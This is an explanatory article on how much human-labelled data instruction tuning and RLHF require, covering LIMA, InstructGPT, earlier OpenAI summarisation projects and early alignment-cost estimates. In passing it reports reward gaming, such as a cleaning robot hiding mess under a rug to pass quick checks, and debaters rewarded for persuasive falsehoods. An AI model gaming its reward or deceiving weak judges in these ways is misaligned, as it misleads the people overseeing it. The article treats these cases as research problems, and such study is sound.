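# How much human-written data instruction tuning needs

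## What is instruction tuning, and what human data goes into it?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer takes a model that continues text and trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers requests instead. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning.

Instruction tuning follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and instruction tuning is usually the first part of it.

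Between 2022 and 2024, several groups found that instruction tuning took far less human-written material than expected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made with tens of thousands of human labels. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a model on 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and tuning mainly teaches it a format. For *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put three examples in the prompt and did no tuning.

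Early plans in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, expected human judgement to be the scarce input. Whether the small numbers in these results ease that worry depends a good deal on what counts as human data and on how one decides that a model has become a good assistant.

### What tuning changes

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, such as one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, began a story about a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine. The researchers chose the prompt to show this contrast, but they did not select among the outputs.

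GPT-3's response here was reasonable by the standard of pretraining, which is to predict the text that comes next. On the web, a request for a story may well appear in a list of similar requests, in which case another request is a good guess at the next line. Lin and colleagues list common ways that base models mishandle a request: repeating the question, inventing extra questions, adding context around the question, or giving a rambling, unhelpful answer.

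A base model does sometimes answer questions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it answered in about half of all tries, although the output they printed was a set of multiple-choice options. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach anything new.

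The distinction between base and tuned models has since become less clear. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, so a recent "base" model may already have been trained on many requests paired with answers.

### The loss

Given k pairs of an instruction and a response, instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

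loss = (1/k) × Σ −log p(response | instruction)

The sum runs over the k pairs, and p(response | instruction) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response, given the instruction. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its loss is about 1.02 (using natural logarithms). If training raises all three to 0.9, the probability rises to about 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.32. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the response.

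Instruction tuning trains the model to make good responses more probable, on average, after their instructions. This is imitation, and it works in nearly the same way as pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the loss function is the same, but the instruction's tokens are masked out so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users will ask. Special markers in the text separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The updates to the model's weights are also smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of each update) was thirty times smaller in instruction tuning than in pretraining.

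The formula is limited because it rewards the model for matching one particular response, without indicating which other responses would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible.

### Demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT set the pattern that developers followed for several years. OpenAI hired contractors to write demonstrations, which are responses for the model to imitate, and tuned GPT-3 on them with the loss above.

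The tuned model then produced several responses to each of many prompts, and labellers ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The reward model treats a human choice between responses A and B as a matter of probability:

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If two responses have equal scores, a labeller has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Only the difference between the scores affects these probabilities. Training raises the probability of the choices that labellers made.

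The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its instruction-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and a model that strays too far can find answers that score well but read badly. No person needs to look at the answers in this stage, because the reward model, once trained on a limited number of human comparisons, can score as many answers as the developer likes.

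Recipes have since grown. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction-tuning examples, most of them written by other models, and about a million preference pairs. It ended with a round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

### Five things that people contribute

The phrase "human data" can cover at least five kinds of work, and a single total hides the mixture.

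Of the kinds of human data, prompts take the least effort to produce. Most prompts in the InstructGPT project came from OpenAI's customers, who typed requests into a web interface for their own purposes. The 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage had no human labels, but they are still a human contribution because they determine which tasks the model practises.

Demonstrations written specifically for instruction tuning take much more work, because somebody has to think of a good answer and write it out in a suitable tone.

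Existing human text falls somewhere between the two. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, where people had written them for other readers. The researchers only had to select these examples. For Stack Exchange, they kept highly rated answers and filtered out those that were too short, too long or in the first person. In the paper's introduction, they say they wrote the other 250 examples by hand, but their breakdown of the data lists 200 that they wrote and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. Some of those 50 were lightly edited.

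Comparison labels record which of two responses a person prefers. Developers use these labels to train the reward model, and the language model being tuned never imitates them directly.

Finally, some labels are used only for evaluation. These are easy to forget, but there can be many of them. Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers compare their model with five others on 300 prompts. That required judging 1,500 pairs of responses, more than the number of training examples.

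Evaluation and training also overlap. Zhou and colleagues saved several versions of their model during training and picked the best by hand, using 50 further prompts. Ouyang and colleagues chose their demonstration-only model by its score under the reward model, so that model also benefited from the comparison labels used to train the reward model.

### Units of account

Even if everyone agreed on which contributions to include, the choice of unit would still matter. LIMA's training set shows how much it matters, even within one small dataset. The shares in the last column come from multiplying the number of examples by the average response length.

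| Source of the response | Human contribution | Examples | Average response, in tokens | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | existing text, selected by filters | 400 | 527 | 31% |
| wikiHow | existing text, sampled by category | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit (r/WritingPrompts) | existing text, selected by hand | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | existing dataset, some examples edited | 50 | 92 | 1% |
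| The researchers | demonstrations written for the purpose | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The researchers wrote a fifth of the examples, but these made up only a tenth of the text. Another fifth came from wikiHow and made up more than half of the text.

Datasets also differ in how many tokens they have per example. LIMA has 1,000 examples and about 750,000 tokens. Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of mostly model-written text, has 52,000 examples and, by Lambert's estimate, roughly 10 million tokens. That is 52 times as many examples as LIMA but only about 13 times as many tokens. Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 (a 2025 dataset of long worked solutions) each have more than a million examples, but OpenThoughts 3 has roughly 20 times as many tokens. These figures don't measure how much of the text people wrote.

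Counting comparisons gives a much larger number than counting prompts for the same labelling work. A labeller who ranks K responses to a prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. In the InstructGPT project, K ranged from four to nine, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons per labeller. These comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they switched to treating all the comparisons from one prompt as one unit.

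Hours of work come closer than the number of examples to what most people mean by human effort. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A thousand demonstrations can therefore easily take longer than a thousand comparisons. A mathematician's hour also costs more than a crowd worker's. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from a model such as GPT-4o. Total spending also includes data that was bought but never used, which a count of training examples leaves out. Lambert thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model.

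A project can therefore use very few examples and a moderate number of tokens but still be expensive. Text from Stack Exchange, by contrast, is plentiful, long and nearly free for the researcher who selects it.

### How researchers measure success

A claim that 1,000 examples are "enough" needs a test that the model passes. The studies in this field rely on three sorts.

One measure is human preference. People compare two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which they prefer its response. It depends on the opponent, and 50% means parity. Ouyang and colleagues used this as their main measure. It may not reflect what users wanted, because the labellers were not the users who wrote the prompts. The labellers also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Their instructions affect the results too. OpenAI told them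 to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

A cheaper option is a model judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of people. AlpacaEval uses one to compute win rates over a fixed set of instructions, and a later version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench uses one to grade answers in two-turn conversations. On AlpacaEval, Hewitt and colleagues compared two base models with versions of the same models tuned on LIMA's examples, and the base models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time.

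Model judges agree with people fairly well. On a sample of 50 comparisons, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 78% to 79% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 78% to 82% of the time. But a model judge can miss obvious errors when an answer is written in an attractive style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used GPT-4o to compare two models' answers to school mathematics problems. One model was tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 problems of the type being tested. The model tuned on LIMA won more often, even though many of its answers were wrong. Lambert complains more generally that a few thousand examples can raise scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench without a matching gain in harder skills.

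The remaining option is a benchmark with checkable answers. GSM8K, the source of those mathematics problems, has questions with numerical answers, such as how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May (72). IFEval tests whether a model follows constraints that a program can verify, such as beginning every sentence of a poem with the letter g. Style can't influence these checks, but they can miss whether an answer is useful, since a bad poem passes if its sentences start with the right letter. These benchmarks also leave out most of what people ask for. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent, while open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no answer key, made up about 57%.

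## What did early alignment plans expect human labels to cost?

When a request has no answer key, somebody has to judge the response. Between about 2015 and 2019, several alignment researchers tried to work out how much of this judging it would take to train a safe AI system. Many of their examples were robots and game-playing programs that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for doing well. Such a program may need thousands of hours of practice, which is more than people can watch.

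Human labels could be a bottleneck for three different reasons. Training might need more labels than anyone can collect. Each label might cost too much, because a careful judgement takes hours or needs an expert. Or people might be unable to judge the work well enough, in which case a larger budget wouldn't help. Any of these problems can occur without the others. A thousand labels is a small number, but if each one takes an engineer a week, the total is about twenty years of work. If the engineer can't spot the mistakes, the labels will be of little use even after all that work.

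### The number of labels

Paul Christiano, who later worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect that many labels would be needed in *Efficient feedback*, an essay from about 2015 or 2016 on the website Arbital. He pointed out that researchers can label a set of pictures once and use it to train many image classifiers, whereas feedback on a model's own behaviour can't be reused in the same way.

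His example is a system that answers questions. One way to train it is to collect questions with answers that people wrote. Later systems can reuse this collection, but the training gives no credit to any answer that differs from the human one. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or should admit that it doesn't know. Another way is to let the system answer and have a person score the result. This rewards whatever answers work, but the scores apply only to the answers that this particular system gave. A new system will give different answers and need new scores, and so will the same system after further training. In the terms used for InstructGPT, the human-written answers are demonstrations and the scores are judgements of a model's responses.

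Christiano thought the expense of human feedback was "a particularly hard constraint for AI control", his term for roughly the alignment problem. He reasoned that more human involvement generally makes a training method safer, and several of the methods he favoured used a lot of it. If feedback is expensive, those methods lose out to ones that involve people less. The expense was also hindering experiments at the time. He wrote only that the cost "may be a long-term obstacle" and gave no figure.

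He also suggested remedies. Developers could train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, much like a reward model in RLHF. They could ask for feedback only where it would be most informative, or combine a little feedback with a lot of other kinds of data.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the first of these remedies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They judged that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. In their method, a person watches two one- to two-second clips of the agent and picks the better one. These choices train a reward model, which scores the agent as in RLHF, while the person continues to compare new clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

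On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback. The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour, and a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

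This greatly reduced the human labeling needed, but feedback could still become outdated. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with a program choosing the clip with the better true score. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley went on and on. Even if few labels were needed, they had to be collected throughout training as the agent changed.

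"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that training on an Atari game took about five hours of labelling, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing, which cost about $25. With the two costs already comparable, the paper reported diminishing returns from reducing the labelling further. DeepMind's 2017 announcement of the work, which its researchers did with OpenAI's, still listed a further reduction in human feedback as something to explore.

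In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to reach tasks much harder than simulated backflips, such as running a business. In a short section on the amount of feedback, they observed that with unlimited data of the right kind and a large enough model, a reward model could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case by storing a table of every situation and its score. The practical question is whether it can become accurate enough on the data that developers can produce or label "within a realistic budget". That depends on how well the model generalises, since a model that generalises better needs fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

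They then suggested that more capable agents might be easier to align. To do well at a broad range of real-world tasks, an agent may have to learn concepts close to the ones people want to teach it, such as fairness, cooperation and an understanding of other minds. If so, people could use those concepts to explain what they want, which could take far less effort than teaching the concepts from scratch.

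Leike and colleagues also worried that even a great many labels might not be enough for an agent that lacks human inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that lead a learner to generalise in one way rather than another. Such an agent may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. They cited adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a model misread them. Developers might also have to give the model the right inductive bias.

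The passage about broad concepts was a conditional suggestion that gave no probability or number of labels, though with hindsight it looks like a forecast of LIMA. The amount of feedback was one of five challenges in the paper, which used its strongest language for reward gaming, in which an agent finds bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The paper described the question of whether developers could overcome this in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

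Christiano made a similar point about general knowledge in *Human in counterfactual loop*, another essay on Arbital. He imagined a system that consults a person on perhaps 0.001% of its decisions (one in 100,000) and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. A weak system would need to consult the person often, but a sophisticated one could draw on related information. For example, if it had heard somebody ask it to be careful with some boxes, it should predict that the person would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without any training examples of dropped boxes. He concluded that overseeing powerful systems may take less human effort than it appears. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he judged that the supply of training data was probably not a "deal-breaker" for a sophisticated learner.

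Many AI researchers Christiano spoke to expected unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, to supply human concepts that people could then use to give instructions in plain language. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but recommended working on existing methods. He meant this as advice about how to do useful research, not as a strong prediction, and he expected future systems to learn from data more efficiently than humans do.

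The largest numbers come from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell considered how to align an AI system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They also hoped to replace human samples with knowledge from books and the internet, but thought that a fairly large number of samples would probably still be necessary. They reasoned that more samples would reduce noise and improve safety, so a developer who doesn't know how many are enough should want a lot. They could not rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of workers, who would together answer questions or judge debates millions or tens of millions of times.

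In a talk at EA Global London in 2018, Askell had given the same range and explained where it came from. Simple image classifiers train on thousands of images. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played nearly 5 million games during training, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, played 180 years of games every day. Teaching human values with the techniques of the time might take a comparable amount of data. The analogy is fairly rough, because both game-playing programs started without any knowledge of their games, whereas a system trained on internet text starts with a lot of information about what people want. Askell also thought that learning people's reasons could reduce the amount of data needed. For example, a system that had learned roughly how much people eat at a meal would not need a label to predict whether somebody would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs.

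### The price of a label

The cost of ten million interactions depends on how long each one takes. In the Atari experiments, contractors took about four seconds per comparison. At that speed, ten million comparisons would take around 11,000 hours and cost about $80,000 at the US minimum wage. Irving and Askell also wanted people to judge debates, and in one of their trials they allowed judges 15 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, ten million judgements would take 2.5 million hours and cost about $18 million at the same wage, excluding the cost of training and checking the judges.

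*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem of scalable oversight, which arises mainly because careful human evaluation takes too long to repeat for every training example. For a robot that cleans an office, a good measure might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Since the developer can't get that measure for every example, they have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass both by hiding the mess under the rug.

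"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) proposed spending a "limited oversight budget" on a small number of careful evaluations, because these take a lot of human time. A cleaning robot would use them to learn which easily observed signs of good work to trust, and when. As a first experiment, the paper suggested showing an agent its reward on a random 10% of its attempts at a simple task and checking whether it learned nearly as fast as when it saw the reward every time. Amodei and colleagues hoped that the robot could learn to clean well from "an extremely small number of detailed evaluations".

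Leike and colleagues raised the same difficulty with an agent that writes fantasy novels, because the user would have to read a whole book to score one attempt. They noted that demonstrations can also be expensive because they have to come from experts at the task, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. Deliberately searching for a reward model's weaknesses and having people review each failure could push the need for data "beyond affordable limits".

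Their one worked estimate concerns films. A great deal of video and prose already contains information about human intentions, and they saw two ways to use it: unsupervised learning, or paying people to annotate it. For the second, they took all the films longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, which run to about 500,000 hours. If annotation takes ten times as long as the film and costs $10 an hour, the total is

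500,000 × 10 × $10 = $50 million

The $50 million figure is over a million times the labour cost for one Atari game. It appears in a footnote as an example of the cost of labelling one large source of data. The paper contains no claim that alignment would require this sum or that it was too much.

The number of labels is a poor guide to how much human time they take. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of an agent's behaviour, while Christiano and colleagues asked them to compare short clips. Their experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but took less than ten times as much human time.

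### Work that people can't judge

Spending more on labels doesn't help if the people giving them get them wrong. Leike and colleagues listed work that an unaided person may be unable to evaluate, such as machine code, a large corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects. They proposed using agents that had learned simpler tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. To help someone evaluate a novel, for example, an assistant could summarise the plot and check the grammar. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next.

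Irving and Askell also worried mainly about whether people would give good answers at all, given their biases and limited knowledge. They were studying debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one was more truthful and useful. If the judge reasons well enough, debate could help them reach conclusions they would have missed alone. But a weak judge might reward persuasive falsehoods, and training would then make the systems better at producing them.

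Since AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell had people play every role. In an informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science, the one layperson present misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so he or she never corrected it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell presented the two trials only as anecdotes, but the first shows why collecting more labels wouldn't fix this kind of error. More verdicts from people with the same misunderstanding would have trained a system to lie more consistently.

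### What a result about small datasets can test

Studies such as LIMA bear most directly on how many labels are needed. If a model with broad knowledge becomes a good assistant after 1,000 examples, that supports Leike and colleagues' suggestion that agents need fewer labels when they already have the relevant concepts. It is also a reason not to estimate the number of labels from programs that learned a game from scratch.

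Even on this question, LIMA's results relate only loosely to the early arguments. Its examples are demonstrations, which developers can reuse, while Christiano's argument was about feedback on a model's own answers. A small set of demonstrations addresses his argument only where imitation works well enough to make that feedback unnecessary. Irving and Askell wanted many samples partly for safety, and a model that does well on a few hundred ordinary prompts may still fail badly on a rare one.

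Readers can't infer the price of each label from the size of a dataset, because it doesn't show the hours, expertise or discarded work behind the examples.

Small datasets provide the least evidence about whether people can judge well enough. When people or a model judge evaluate answers by preference, the evaluation will also miss any mistake the judges can't see. Irving and Askell proposed experiments that avoid this by using questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not.

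## How many human labels did InstructGPT use?

OpenAI began collecting human labels for language models in 2019, and its projects used tens of thousands of them over the next three years. The best known project, InstructGPT, followed two smaller ones by many of the same researchers. The earlier projects give better evidence than InstructGPT of what extra labels add, because the researchers varied the number of labels.

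### Two earlier projects

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, the model that preceded GPT-3. In two of their four tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book in a set style, either cheerful or full of physical detail. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. After GPT-2 was trained using 5,000 choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for detail. They also preferred its continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained to get high scores from a program that rates how positive a text is.

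Increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 20,000 made almost no difference on these tasks. Models trained on 5,000 labels won 48% and 47% of comparisons with models trained on 20,000. Quality fell only with fewer than 5,000 labels.

The other two tasks, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, used 60,000 labels each and had worse results. The model mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but they preferred summaries that a program made by copying the first three sentences even more. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, so a labeller who looked mainly for copying could work fast. When choosing among four options, two researchers agreed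 about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Ziegler and colleagues named data quality as the limiting factor. I expect more labels from the same process would only have taught the model to copy more reliably.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts and put much more work into training and supervising the labellers. During paid training, new labellers could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time,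 while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The resulting dataset had 64,832 comparisons between two summaries, close to the number of labels in the earlier project, but this time the model wrote good summaries. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the models trained on feedback writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The project also used larger models than the 2019 one, so better labels don't explain all of the improvement.

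Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added only a little over 3%.

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours. The researchers couldn't spend as many hours on demonstrations, so their results don't show that comparisons are the better use of a labeller's time. In addition to the 64,832 comparisons, the researchers used about 117,000 existing summaries by Reddit users in the first stage of training.

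### InstructGPT's three datasets

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to whatever customers might ask. Each of the three training stages had its own set of prompts.

| Training stage | What labellers did with each prompt | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | wrote a response | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | ranked four to nine responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
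| Reinforcement learning | nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers supplied most of the prompts overall, but labellers wrote 89% of those used for demonstrations. At the start, customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers had to invent tasks, basing some of them on uses people had described when applying for access. OpenAI then trained an early model on some of the demonstrations and let customers try it in a web interface. The instructions customers typed there became the prompts for the later stages.

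The 13,000 demonstrations cover fewer than 13,000 separate tasks. Labellers sometimes wrote one instruction with several solved examples, such as a request to classify the mood of a tweet followed by tweets and their moods. The researchers turned each solved example into a training item by placing the others in its prompt, so one instruction with five examples could yield five demonstrations.

Most demonstrations were also very short. Responses to labellers' prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. Responses to customers' prompts averaged 88. Multiplying these averages by the number of prompts gives about 555,000 tokens for the demonstrations. LIMA's dataset, which later became famous for being small, has 1,000 responses totalling about 685,000 tokens by the same method. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but InstructGPT's demonstrations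 probably contained less text than LIMA's.

### From rankings to comparisons

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons 33,207 rankings would contain if every ranking had the smallest possible K, and if every ranking had the largest.

| Unit | If K were always 4 | If K were always 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 33,207 | 33,207 |
| Responses to read | 132,828 | 298,863 |
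| Comparisons between neighbours in a ranking | 99,621 | 265,656 |
| All comparisons | 199,242 | 1,195,452 |

InstructGPT's reward model could therefore have had about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons to learn from. It used somewhat fewer than the rankings imply because the researchers dropped ties.

Many of these comparisons are redundant. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. Eight comparisons between neighbours determine a full ranking of nine responses, and the other 28 follow from them.

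The number of responses people read is a better guide to their effort than the number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons required people to read about 130,000 summaries, nearly the same as the lower figure for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's dataset had between 3 and 18 times as many comparisons as theirs, but at most 2.3 times as many responses to read.

Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label each comparison in most cases, citing cost. Stiennon and colleagues had made the same choice, although they found that taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Both teams preferred to spend the money on labelling more examples.

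### The labellers and their hours

About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and chose them with a screening test. The test checked whether candidates noticed sensitive content, whether their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to make it easy to talk with its members. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

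The researchers hired a second group of labellers to check whether the model had merely learned this group's tastes. The second group took no screening test and produced no training data. Its members agreed with each other slightly more often than the original team did (77% versus 73%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Labels from a few dozen people thus generalized well to other contractors from the same companies, though these results are weak evidence about the wider public.

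OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* puts the human feedback for InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours, or 500 hours per contractor. Labellers wrote demonstrations or ranked responses for about 65,000 prompts, including those set aside for checking the models during development. If all the hours went into these prompts, each took about 18 minutes on average. Some of the time may have gone into the final evaluation, which would lower the average, but it is still far longer than the four seconds that contractors spent on each comparison of Atari clips. Before ranking responses, InstructGPT's labellers had to read several of them, rate each from 1 to 7 and answer questions about it, such as whether it made up facts.

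The published version of the InstructGPT paper doesn't give the wages or the total pay, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in its checklist. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost $145,000, about 4,000 times the labour cost for one Atari game. The 20,000 hours are still less than 1% of the time that Irving and Askell's ten million debate judgements would take.

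### What the labels achieved

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only the information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

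A carefully written prompt closed some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for text that, placed before a request, would make GPT-3 follow instructions. They kept the version that scored best under the reward model, so the choice still relied on the labellers' rankings used to build that model. With this text in its prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%.

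Training on demonstrations alone did better than prompting, and adding the reward model and reinforcement learning did better still. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-only model of the same size 73% of the time. That gain came from both 33,000 additional ranking tasks and a different training method. As with the summaries, nobody tested how well the model would have done if labellers had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations.

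The demonstration-only model, trained on 13,000 demonstrations, also beat models trained on far more data. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both are collections of existing datasets for language tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each task. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's output to the demonstration-only model's 30% of the time, and the T0 model's 27% of the time. Against InstructGPT, the figures were 22% and 21%. Labellers rated both models about as highly as GPT-3 with a prompt that took the researchers two hours to write.

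Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that academic datasets favour tasks a program can grade, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. The second is that the datasets lack the variety of real requests. More examples of the same kind were unlikely to help, since the reward model's scores for the FLAN model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

This comparison favoured InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from the same web interface as most of its training prompts, though from different customers. On several academic benchmarks, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3. Mixing pretraining text into this stage reversed much of the decline, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests. The FLAN and T0 results are good evidence that a small dataset that matches how the model will be used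 can beat a large one that doesn't, but weaker evidence that 13,000 examples are enough in general.

Tuning also took little computation compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. Training on the demonstrations took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. The difference in the amount of text was even larger. Stiennon and colleagues' GPT-3-style models had trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens, at least 350,000 times the length of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

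### Would fewer labels have been enough?

The usual figures of 13,000 and 33,000 count only the prompts used for training. Labellers also ranked responses to 17,887 prompts that the researchers used to check the reward model, more than half as many as the 33,000, and compared finished models on a separate test set. The figures also omit the screening test and the time researchers spent writing instructions and answering questions. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their own counts similarly left out the test questions used to find good workers and the answers they discarded from bad ones. They noted that in a short project this uncounted work can easily exceed the labels used for training.

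Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults had little to do with the number of labels. The model produced several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. When the model was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward responses that admit uncertainty. Another 10,000 rankings made under those instructions could have strengthened this tendency. They proposed having people search for the model's failures and collecting labels on those.

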